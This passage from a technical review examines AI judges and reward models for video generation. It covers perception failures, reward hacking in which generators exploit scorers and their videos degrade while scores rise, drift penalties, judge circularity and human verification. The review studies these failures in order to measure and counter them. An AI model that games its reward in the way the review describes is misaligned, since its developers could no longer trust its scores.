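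More frames help only if they include the missing moment. When Feng and colleagues added two frames that showed it, models that had correctly answered "unclear" could usually give the order of events. Adding two frames from near the start and end of the clip instead barely changed accuracy.

A judge that sees only a few frames of a video can easily miss a brief event. Eight evenly spaced frames from a five-second video are about 0.7 seconds apart, so a fault that lasts 0.2 seconds has about a 28% chance of appearing in one of them. At four frames a second the chance is 80%, and at eight the fault always appears.

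Even so, Lin and colleagues found that sampling one, two, four or eight frames a second made little difference to how closely three judges matched human physics scores. Perhaps most faults in those videos lasted long enough to appear at any of these rates. The judges may also have failed to recognise brief faults even when the sampled frames showed them.

The second explanation is plausible because models can miss motion that is obvious in the frames. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models videos of a single object moving left, right, up or down. Most models named the direction correctly about 25% of the time, no better than guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 53.5%. For one of the models, LLaVA-Video, a simple classifier could recover the direction from the vision encoder's output 99.8% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 27.6% of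 the time.

Lee and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of the examples in one of LLaVA-Video's training sets depend on direction. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 synthetic videos raised its accuracy to 99.7% on similar videos, but it did less well on videos with realistic objects and backgrounds. Newer models may have overcome this problem, as they have with order. Neither benchmark tests speed, so a judge that passes both might still accept a video in which a falling cup takes ten seconds to reach the floor.

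A fixed metric can sometimes use information that an AI judge doesn't report. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) calculates five geometric properties of the features that an image encoder extracts from successive frames. These properties separated realistic from impossible videos with 98.3% accuracy on one benchmark and 93.3% on another, while GPT-4o and Gemini were near chance. Using them to choose the best of several videos from MAGI-1 raised that model's score on a physics benchmark from 50.0% to 64.5%.

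AI judges are most reliable when the answer is a visible end result. *CaliBench* (2026) has a video-language model record how random events turn out in generated videos, such as which card appears or where a pendulum goes. The model's record matched a person's in 152 of 162 videos, and in every video of dice. The model didn't have to judge whether the dice rolled naturally.

### Which movements improved with training

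This difference may help explain which movements improved when Furuta and colleagues trained their video generator on Gemini's judgments. Before this training, Gemini rated the generator best at bending or tearing things and at moving them in a given direction. These actions mostly need two-dimensional movement of something already in the first frame. Gemini rated it worse at removing objects, handling several objects and making things fall, which can involve depth, several steps or objects that have not yet appeared.

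The researchers suggest that training helped most with several objects and with falls because a judge can fairly easily tell success from failure in these cases. Both also started low, which left more room to improve. However, object removal started low too and gained less, which gives some support to the researchers' explanation.

However, Gemini provided both the training labels and this breakdown, so the same errors could affect both. For example, one prompt describes a water bottle moving from left to right. If Gemini 1.5 Pro was as poor at judging direction as the later Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would have accepted many videos in which the bottle moved the wrong way. The original generator would then have seemed better at directional movement than it was, and training would have done little to improve it. Human judgments for each type of movement would show whether this happened.

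## What happens when a generator is trained too hard on a score?

Training a generator on a score usually improves its videos at first. If training goes on long enough, the videos can turn dark, lose detail or stop moving while the score keeps rising. This is called reward hacking. It may also explain why VLM-RLAIF's gains disappeared on a test with fixed answers, though the evidence for reward hacking is more direct in generators. Developers can delay the decline in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

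### How the gap grows

Training a generator on a fairly accurate scorer can still make its videos worse. Suppose that 79% of a generator's videos are poor and score 0, and 20% are good and score 1. The other 1% are also poor, but the scorer wrongly gives them a 2 because they look dark and glossy. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy, in which a lower β lets the generator move further from the original model.

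| | Poor, score 0 | Good, score 1 | Poor but overrated, score 2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.22 |
| β = 1 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0.49 |
| β = 0.5 | 28% | 53% | 19% | 0.91 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% | 1.88 |

The average score rises in every row, but the share of good videos rises to 53% and then falls to 12%. A test of the scorer on the original model's videos would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one random pair in 250 contains both a good video and an overrated one.

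In practice, the scorer's errors also grow as the generator moves away from the videos the scorer learned from. The scorer will rate some of the new videos too low and others too high. Training makes the underrated videos rarer and the overrated ones more common, so the errors don't cancel out.

### Scores that rise as videos get worse

Furuta and colleagues used DPO to train their generator on HPSv2. As training continued, the HPSv2 score rose, but Gemini accepted a much smaller share of the videos. The frames became darker, and the movement did not improve. Training on PickScore caused similar problems.

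The curve shows Gemini's verdicts, not people's. For the results given earlier, the researchers chose the best of the last five saved copies of each model. In those results, people accepted more videos from the HPSv2 model than from the original, so training on HPSv2 can help if it stops in time.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026) measured a decline in more detail in *CORE*. They trained the open generator Wan2.1-1.3B with gradients from a frozen model that scores latents, the design used in PRFL. To limit drift, they also kept fine-tuning the generator on reference videos.

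| | Start | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Scorer's average for generated videos | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Scorer's average for reference videos | 0.551 | 0.554 | 0.540 |
| Dynamic degree | 68.1% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Imaging quality | 67.9 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| Subject consistency | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Variety compared with reference videos | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

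The number of moving videos fell from 49 out of 72 to 20. Subject consistency rose, as it tends to when videos have little motion. The last row compares how far apart similar videos lie in the scorer's internal features, and a value below 1 means the generated videos are more alike than the reference videos. The generated videos had clustered in a region of this feature space that the scorer rated highly but had no training examples from.

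Without the fine-tuning on reference videos, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos were blurred by update 15, showed grid patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues attribute this speed partly to the gradient's direct route from scorer to generator. It passes through only one denoising step and no decoder, so small changes to the latent can raise the score.

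The paper's figures for the frozen scorer don't fully agree. Elsewhere it reports dynamic degree after 500 steps as about the same as at the start, and imaging quality as 60.0. Both sets of figures show a decline, but they differ on whether movement or picture quality fell first. PRFL's developers found more movement after training, so a frozen latent scorer doesn't always make videos still.

### Failures in images and in video

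Research on image generators has documented more kinds of failure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2, on an object detector and on a reward model that scores how well the image matches the prompt. HPSv2 led to vivid, over-saturated pictures. The other two led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. All three rewards led to distorted or duplicated objects, such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs.

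The scorers often missed these faults. The researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with such a fault. HPSv2 gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 pairs.

Similar style changes occur in video. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that training Wan2.1-1.3B on PickScore or VideoReward produced styles that the prompts hadn't requested. A measure of variety fell from 58.6 to 29.5 with PickScore and to 52.4 with VideoReward. The evidence for distorted objects is weaker, because the paper shows only examples of visible distortions after 100 steps of training on a single prompt and doesn't count how often they occurred. The loss of movement that Su and colleagues measured has no equivalent in still images.

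### Penalties for drift

The usual remedy is to keep the generator close to its starting point or to real data. In the experiment with the frozen latent scorer, fine-tuning on reference videos turned a collapse within 100 updates into a slower decline, but it held back learning. Su and colleagues found no clear upward trend in the training reward over 2,500 updates, although the saved copies in their table scored higher. They conclude that a frozen scorer leads either to rapid exploitation or to little improvement.

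The form of the penalty matters too. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's videos, so it barely rises as a kind of video goes from rare to nearly absent. Suppose half of the original model's videos contain movement. If training reduces that share to 1%, the divergence is 0.64, and if the share falls to 0.01%, the divergence is 0.69. When the divergence is averaged over the original model's videos instead, the same drop from 1% to 0.01% raises it from 1.61 to 3.91.

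DDRL, a method covered in Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO, uses the reversed form with real data in place of the original model's videos. The survey reports that DDRL's developers tested it with over a million GPU-hours and 10,000 human evaluations. Another method, GARDO, applies the penalty mainly where the scorer is uncertain, which leaves the generator freer elsewhere but doesn't help if the scorer is confidently wrong. No penalty of this kind corrects the scorer's mistakes, so developers still have to choose between less drift and more learning.

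### Several scores at once

Training on several scores can help because a fault that doesn't lower one score may lower another. When Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with the object detector, the image generator improved more steadily than with either alone. The pictures were still over-saturated and contained distorted objects, because neither scorer reliably penalised these faults.

The researchers then added a judge for this fault. They prompted Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without further training, to decide whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used software to refine the prompt on about 200 labelled images. This judge favoured the clean image in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to the other two scorers raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.48 to 0.58. The aesthetics rating fell from 0.60 to 0.52, partly because the colours became less vivid.

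The added scorer helped because it covered a known gap, so a developer has to find a fault before adding a scorer for it. For video, the added scorer would also have to compare frames.

### Cleaner labels and a flatter reward

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to make the scorer itself harder to exploit, starting with simpler human labels. Annotators marked 250,000 training videos as pass or fail on specific qualities, such as whether bodies were deformed. In a test, five annotators agreed more on these labels than on comparisons between two videos (kappa of 0.49 versus 0.35). The researchers then paired passing videos with failing ones, even when the prompts differed.

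Ordinary Bradley–Terry training only pushes passing videos above failing ones. If a failing video scores 0, the loss is close to zero whether a passing video scores 3 or 9. The scorer may therefore give a 9 for some irrelevant feature, and the generator will learn to produce that feature. To prevent this, Lian and colleagues also pair passing videos with each other and use this loss:

loss = −½ log sigmoid(gap) − ½ log sigmoid(−gap)

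The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two videos have the same score, and is about 3 when the scores are 3 and 9. The table shows how this could change the advantages in a GRPO group of four videos.

| Video | Ordinary score | Advantage | Flatter score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 | −1.15 | 0 | −1.71 |
| Passes | 3 | −0.23 | 3 | +0.45 |
| Passes | 3 | −0.23 | 3 | +0.45 |
| Passes, with the irrelevant feature | 9 | +1.61 | 3.5 | +0.81 |

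Training on the ordinary scores makes two good videos less likely because a third has an extreme score, whereas training on the flatter scores makes all three more likely.

The ordinary and flatter scorers were about equally accurate (77.6% and 78.3%), but the generator HunyuanVideo improved more on two measures when trained with the flatter one. Its VideoReward motion score rose from −0.10 to 0.17 with the ordinary scorer and to 0.33 with the flatter one. Its VBench-2.0 score for how realistic people look rose from 0.843 to 0.869 and 0.900, respectively. Both measures are automatic, so they can miss some of the same faults as the scorers.

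Flattening can also go too far. Adding a loss that trained the scorer to classify videos as pass or fail left its accuracy on pairs at 78.3%, but the average gap between passing and failing videos shrank from 3.72 to 2.97, and the generator's motion score reached only 0.12. A scorer's accuracy on pairs is evidently a poor guide to how well a generator will learn from that scorer.

### Detailed questions for a frozen judge

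To get more detail than a single score provides, *Diffusion-DRF* uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a judge, again without further training, and gives it about five yes/no questions for each prompt. The questions cover how well the video matches the prompt, its physics and its picture quality. For each question, the method prepares an answer in advance, made up of "yes" and a short explanation. It then trains the generator so that the judge, given the generated video, assigns a higher probability to that answer.

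For questions about physics and quality, the judge also receives a real video with the same caption to compare against. The gradient passes back through the judge, the decoder and the last four denoising steps.

| Training signal | VBench-2.0 total | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 52.99 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 29.5 |
| VideoReward | 53.55 | 52.4 |
| Frozen judge, one yes/no question | 53.70 | Not reported |
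| Frozen judge, full method | 55.38 | 64.4 |

These totals come from the best saved copy of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training. In longer runs, the PickScore model soon fell far below the original model, and the VideoReward model improved before declining. The full method stayed above the original for longer, but it too collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

The method's advantage depends on using all its parts together. Training on only one of the three groups of questions left the generator slightly worse than before, with totals of 51.8 to 52.5. The total was 53.15 without the real videos and 53.30 without the explanations. Repeated runs of the full method varied by about 0.26, so neither of these two versions clearly improved on the original generator. Replacing the explanations with unrelated ones of the same length lowered the total to 52.47, which suggests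 that the content of the explanations matters.

The method needs a captioned real video for every training prompt. It also took 158 GPU-hours to reach its best result, compared with 50 for VideoReward. The judge received only ten frames from each video. With two frames, the total score dropped to 50.83, below the original.

### Updating the scorer with the generator

Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, keeps the scorer up to date. In each round, the scorer trains for ten steps on new videos from the generator, then the generator trains for one step. The scorer learns to rank good reference videos above both generated videos and bad reference videos. Without the bad reference videos, it could succeed just by learning to recognise generated footage.

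Updating the scorer was not enough by itself. In early versions, the generator had to reach a fixed high score that the updated scorer almost never gave, so every training step kept pushing it toward a higher score. Dynamic degree rose to between 84% and 90%, then fell to between 17% and 19% as the videos became almost still.

CoRe therefore compares each generated video with a reference video for the same prompt. Once the generated video scores as high as the reference, the generator is no longer rewarded for scoring higher. This happened on 44% of the generator's training steps. Another training term keeps the two videos close in the scorer's features. Starting from the same copy of the generator, 100 steps with a fixed target score gave a dynamic degree of 57%. Using the reference video's score as the target gave 69%, and adding the other term raised this to 82% or 85%, depending on the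 term's weight.

The overall benefit is less certain. The paper reports that CoRe raised the average of six VBench measures from 81.4 to 84.1, but that result matches none of the runs in the paper's full list. The two final versions in that list average 81.0 and 81.4, because the gain in movement came with drops in imaging quality, from 67.9 to about 61, and in subject consistency, from 96.4 to about 91.

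The scorer's training pairs come from VideoDPO, which labels pairs using VBench scores, according to Furuta and colleagues. VBench is also the main test, so CoRe may have learned to favour some of the qualities that VBench scores highly. The method has so far worked on one small generator. Pulling each video towards a reference may also limit how far the generator can improve on its references.

### Are prompted judges harder to exploit?

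None of these experiments shows that a prompted general judge resists exploitation better than a small trained scorer. The idea is plausible because a general model has learned from much more varied material and may rate unusual videos more sensibly. Hong and colleagues' prompted judge detected faults that trained scorers missed, but accuracy on a fixed set of images doesn't show whether a judge stays accurate as a generator adapts to it.

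*Diffusion-DRF* provides the closest comparison. With one yes/no question, the frozen judge's best result was about as good as VideoReward's, and it was also unstable over longer training. Training stayed stable for longer only with detailed questions, explanations and real videos for comparison. VideoReward had none of these, so the experiment supports detailed feedback more than it supports general judges.

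Researchers have tested other prompted judges with less training. Furuta and colleagues trained on only one or two batches of Gemini's verdicts, and they reported how the videos changed with much longer training for HPSv2 but not for Gemini. The TVRL runs with Qwen3.5-9B lasted 100 updates. In both cases the generator received no gradient from the judge, whereas the frozen latent scorer supplied one at every update. Part of the apparent difference between judges and scorers may therefore come from how hard researchers trained against them and whether the generator received their gradients.

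## How much human checking supports these results?

People have checked generated videos much more than answers about videos. ChatGPT graded the answers in the main tests of VLM-RLAIF and LLaVA-Hound-DPO. Studies of generated video usually include human ratings, but few report how much the raters agreed.

| Study | Judge in training | Judge in the main tests | Human ratings | Rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
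| VLM-RLAIF | The SFT model itself, through a reward model | ChatGPT | None in the main tests | – |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | ChatGPT, reading captions | ChatGPT | None | – |
| Oracle-RLAIF | GPT-4o | An answer key, on Video-MME | None in the main tests | – |
| VideoPrefer and VideoRM | GPT-4V, plus people in one version | People | Five raters, on 200 prompts and then 100 | No figure |
| Furuta and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini, GPT-4o and people | Apparently 1,280 for each of 12 models | No figure |
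| VideoReward | A reward model trained on human labels | The same reward model, and people | 182,000 compared pairs, mostly for training | No headline figure |
| VideoScore2 | People and Claude | People | About 27,000 rated videos, mostly for training | No headline figure |

Furuta and colleagues don't give the number of ratings or raters, but the number of ratings can probably be inferred from the percentages. Every human result on the test prompts is a multiple of 1/320 (13.44%, for example, is 43/320), which is consistent with eight videos for each of 40 prompts. The results on the 120 training prompts are consistent with 960 videos, also eight per prompt.

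Agreement between human raters shows how well a judge could be expected to do. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4V's 69.65% match with human labels to the roughly 70% agreement between two people, which may have made GPT-4V look closer to human performance than it was. If two equally reliable people agree 70% of the time, each sides with the consensus about 82% of the time. GPT-4V should be compared with that 82% if the human labels combine several people's ratings.

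The sample size is also missing. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on GPT-4V's score would be about 6 points, and with 2,000 it would be about 2.

### When one judge labels the training data and grades the test

LLaVA-Hound-DPO is the clearest case of the same model judging both the training data and the results. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* uses the older question sets and a benchmark of its own, whose questions were generated from detailed captions. ChatGPT again scores each answer out of 5 using the caption, and a score of 3 or more counts as correct. The researchers deliberately used the same version of ChatGPT that had labelled the training pairs. The same cutoff separated better from worse answers in those pairs, so training pushed the model towards answers that the benchmark counts as correct.

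Average accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.5% on three sets of videos from the training sources, and from 56.5% to 66.2% on four others. Judging by the average scores, the answers seem to have improved less than this. On the MSVD videos, the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose by 6.7 percentage points. Each of those answers gained at least one point, which should have raised the average score by at least 0.067. The average rose only from 3.09 to 3.12, so some other scores must have fallen. One possible reason is that the training pairs treated a 3 and a 5 alike, so training did little to favor answers scoring above 3.

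When the same AI judge provides the training feedback and grades the results, measured accuracy can rise even if the model gets no more answers right. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong answers that sound plain and 40% of wrong answers that sound detailed. If all the answers sound plain, measured accuracy is 62%. If training makes them all sound detailed without correcting any, it rises to 70%. Another judge with the same weakness would produce the same gain, so switching judges helps only if the new one makes different mistakes.

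VLM-RLAIF has a looser link between training and evaluation, since ChatGPT wrote more than half of its SFT examples and later graded its tests. Oracle-RLAIF avoids this problem on Video-MME, because the benchmark's answer key doesn't depend on GPT-4o's preferences.

Wu and colleagues trained the generator ModelScopeT2V with the gradient of VideoRM, a reward model, and its videos then scored higher on several other reward models as well. This is weak evidence that the videos improved, because VideoRM was developed from an image scorer and could share some of the other models' blind spots. Five people also compared videos for 100 prompts and preferred the trained generator's, which is better evidence.

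In the experiment that used Gemini's verdicts, DPO raised people's acceptance rate by 14.7 points and Gemini's by 3.5. If the generator had only learned to produce outputs that Gemini accepts, Gemini's rate should have risen more than people's. The use of Gemini as a judge in both training and evaluation therefore cannot explain the main result.

### How closely does Gemini match people?

Furuta and colleagues first tested Gemini on pairs of real and generated videos. They assumed that the real video was always better, and Gemini preferred it 90.3% of the time. This is an easy test because their generator's resolution is so low that blur alone could identify many of its videos. Training depends on the harder task of telling good generated videos from bad ones.

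The test probably also used a different procedure. Gemini accepted about half of the generated videos in the later evaluation, so if it had given only accept or reject verdicts here, it would have accepted both videos in many pairs, and those verdicts would not have shown a preference.

Gemini was also far less strict than people. It accepted 52.7% of the original model's videos, while people accepted 19.4%. If both rated the same 1,280 videos, Gemini accepted 674 and people accepted 248, so people must have rejected at least 426 (63%) of the videos Gemini accepted. The two could then agree on at most 67% of all the videos. They would agree on 48% by chance, so kappa could not exceed about 0.36.

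A lenient judge can still be useful for training if the videos it accepts are better on average than those it rejects. At best, people would accept 37% of the videos Gemini accepted and none of those it rejected. The actual figures may be much closer together, but the published results don't include them.

The strongest-looking evidence is a correlation of 0.746 between Gemini's acceptance rates and people's. It uses average rates for 12 models: the original, the control trained without labels, and the ten trained with different rewards and methods. Averaging over hundreds of videos hides disagreements about individual videos. With only 12 data points, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.30 to 0.92.

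Much of the correlation comes from the two models trained on Gemini's verdicts, which had the highest acceptance rates from both Gemini and people. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only 0.38. But on the test prompts alone, the correlation is above 0.7 with or without these two models, largely because both Gemini and people gave the overfitted models low acceptance rates. So Gemini seems able to recognise when a generator has become clearly worse.

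Across the 160 prompts, the correlation between Gemini's average and people's falls to 0.231, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. HPSv2's correlation with people's average is 0.163, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people consider many qualities at once and that AI judges may reproduce only some of them.

Neither correlation measures whether Gemini picks the better of two videos made from the same prompt, which is what matters most for DPO. A judge could be too lenient on every prompt about folding cloth and still rank the videos for each prompt correctly. It could also match people's average for each prompt while accepting the wrong videos.

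### How certain is the improvement on new prompts?

The most important human result is the improvement on the 40 test prompts, where DPO on Gemini's verdicts raised acceptance from 58 of 320 videos (18.1%) to 90 (28.1%). If all the ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.181 × 0.819 / 320 + 0.281 × 0.719 / 320) = 0.033

The 95% interval for the 10-point gain would then run from about 3.5 to 16.5 points.

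The ratings come in groups of eight videos per prompt. If a generator can't show a bottle opener going into a drawer, all eight attempts will probably fail, so rating all eight adds little information beyond rating one. The whole gain is 32 extra accepted videos, which could come from just four prompts that went from no accepted videos to eight.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + 7ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings of videos made from the same prompt and 7 is the number of other videos in each group.

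| Correlation within a prompt (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent ratings per model | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 3.5 to 16.5 points |
| 0.1 | 188 | 1.5 to 18.5 points |
| 0.2 | 133 | About 0 to 20 points |
| 0.4 | 84 | −2.6 to 22.6 points |

These intervals may be somewhat too wide, because both models received the same prompts. A hard prompt lowers both acceptance rates, so subtracting one rate from the other removes some of its effect. The remaining uncertainty comes from how much the gain varies from prompt to prompt, which the published averages don't show.

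The 14.7-point gain over all 160 prompts is much less likely to be due to chance. Its interval is 11 to 18 points if the ratings are independent and 9 to 20 if ρ is 0.2. But three-quarters of those prompts also appeared in training, so the gain is weaker evidence of improvement on new prompts.

Spreading the same number of ratings over more prompts would narrow the interval without adding work for the raters. With two videos for each of 160 new prompts and a ρ of 0.2, the interval for a 10-point gain would be about 3 to 17 points instead of 0 to 20.

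### LiFT: reasons as well as ratings

A small set of human ratings can support much more training if a reward model learns from it. For *LiFT*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) collected about 10,000 ratings from ten student annotators. The annotators rated generated videos as good, normal or bad on how well they matched the prompt, how smooth the motion was and how good the picture looked, and gave a reason for each rating. The researchers trained a reward model, LiFT-Critic, to write both the rating and the reason.

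| Average accuracy on the test ratings | Ratings only | Ratings and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| LiFT-Critic, 13B | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| LiFT-Critic, 40B | 87.1% | 93.6% |

For comparison, GPT-4o reached 70.0% with a prompt alone. Adding reasons halved the larger model's errors and made the smaller model about as accurate as the larger one without reasons. A note about a distorted hand gives a model a specific flaw to look for, unlike a rating of "bad".

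The researchers also used the model to find mistakes in the human labels. After removing obvious errors, they trained a first version of the model on half the data and had it rate the other half. They kept the labels where the model and the annotators agreed, and people decided the rest. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Letting an earlier version of the model help decide which answers count as correct saves human work, but it may make the final accuracy look too high if the test ratings were made this way. The paper doesn't say whether they were. VideoScore2 saved human work by having Claude write out the reasons, but this brought another model's judgment into the labels.

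LiFT-Critic then rated 40,000 videos from the generator CogVideoX-2B on all three qualities, producing 120,000 ratings based on about 10,000 human ones. Wang and colleagues trained the generator on these videos with a form of RWR. Each video's weight was the average over the three qualities, with "good" counting as 0.9, "normal" as 0.2 and "bad" as 0.05. They added about 20,000 real videos to keep people and objects consistent from frame to frame.

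People compared the trained model with the original generator and the larger CogVideoX-5B on 120 prompts, with six votes per comparison. The trained model did better than both. The paper describes three positive votes out of six as a majority, although that is half. The trained model also beat CogVideoX-5B on all 16 VBench measures, but some margins were tiny, such as 62.85 against 62.78 for dynamic degree.

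### MSRL: learning to compare from text first

Another way to save human labels is to teach a reward model how to make comparisons before it receives any videos. Preferences between written answers are far more plentiful than preferences between videos. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, use them in a training process with three stages:

1. **Text.** The model learns the format from 40,000 comparisons with written reasons. It then practises on 400,000 more with GRPO, earning a reward when it chooses the answer marked as better.
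2. **Captions.** It trains on about 19,000 comparisons of images and videos, with GPT-5's captions in place of the pictures. It also learns to reproduce the captions and its own best reasoning when it receives the pictures themselves.
3. **Images and videos.** It trains on about 20,000 comparisons with the original pictures.

Human video labels are even scarcer than these totals suggest. Of the roughly 6,900 video comparisons in the last stage, only 2,056, or about 30%, come from a dataset of human preferences. Another 2,343 come from LLaVA-Hound's data, which ChatGPT labelled, and 2,500 come from VideoDPO, which uses VBench scores.

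The table compares MSRL with a model of the same size (8B) that trained only on the images and videos.

| Accuracy of the 8B model | Images and videos only | MSRL | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 78.2% | 80.1% | People |
| GenAI-Bench, generated videos | 68.3% | 81.4% | People |
| Answers about videos | 80.6% | 85.5% | Apparently ChatGPT |

The large gain on GenAI-Bench partly reflects the 8B model's weak baseline of 68.3%. The 4B model trained only on images and videos scored 75.9% on the same test, and MSRL raised that score by less than 5 points. The gain on answers about videos may show closer agreement with ChatGPT rather than with people, because the training pairs and the test both seem to come from the LLaVA-Hound project.

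Wang and colleagues removed one stage at a time to find out which mattered most, and tested the model on answers about images. Accuracy fell from 75.9% to 68.8% without the text stage, but only to 72.6% without the last stage. They did not run this test on video. A model can probably learn from text how to weigh an error against a missing detail, but text cannot teach it what a badly moving hand looks like, and captions help only if they mention the fault.

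### Checking disputed and random labels

People can also check part of a judge's work instead of labelling everything themselves. LiFT sends reviewers the disputed cases, where they are most likely to find a mistake. Suppose annotators mark 10,000 videos as pass or fail with a 10% error rate, and a model has a 15% error rate. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 2,200 videos. Reviewing those videos, less than a quarter of the total, would uncover 850 of the annotators' 1,000 mistakes.

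The other 150 mistakes are on videos where both are wrong, so nobody reviews them. Such shared mistakes would be more common if the model had learned its mistakes from the annotators, or if two AI judges tended to miss the same things. For example, if neither judge notices that a cup has vanished, reviewing their disagreements won't reveal the error.

Gemini labelled 15,360 videos for training in the experiment by Furuta and colleagues. If people had checked 400 of them at random, less than 3% of the total, they could have estimated how often Gemini was wrong to within about 5 percentage points. Checking several videos for each of many prompts would also have shown whether Gemini ranked them in the right order. Having two people rate each video would have shown how much of the disagreement with Gemini came from inconsistency between human raters.

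Some benchmarks keep only the pairs on which annotators agree, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases. Suppose annotators agree on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge is right on 85% of those and 55% of the rest. The judge would score 85% on the benchmark but only 76% on all 1,000 pairs. Training data normally include both agreed and disputed pairs, and the share of close pairs can grow as a generator improves and its worst videos disappear.
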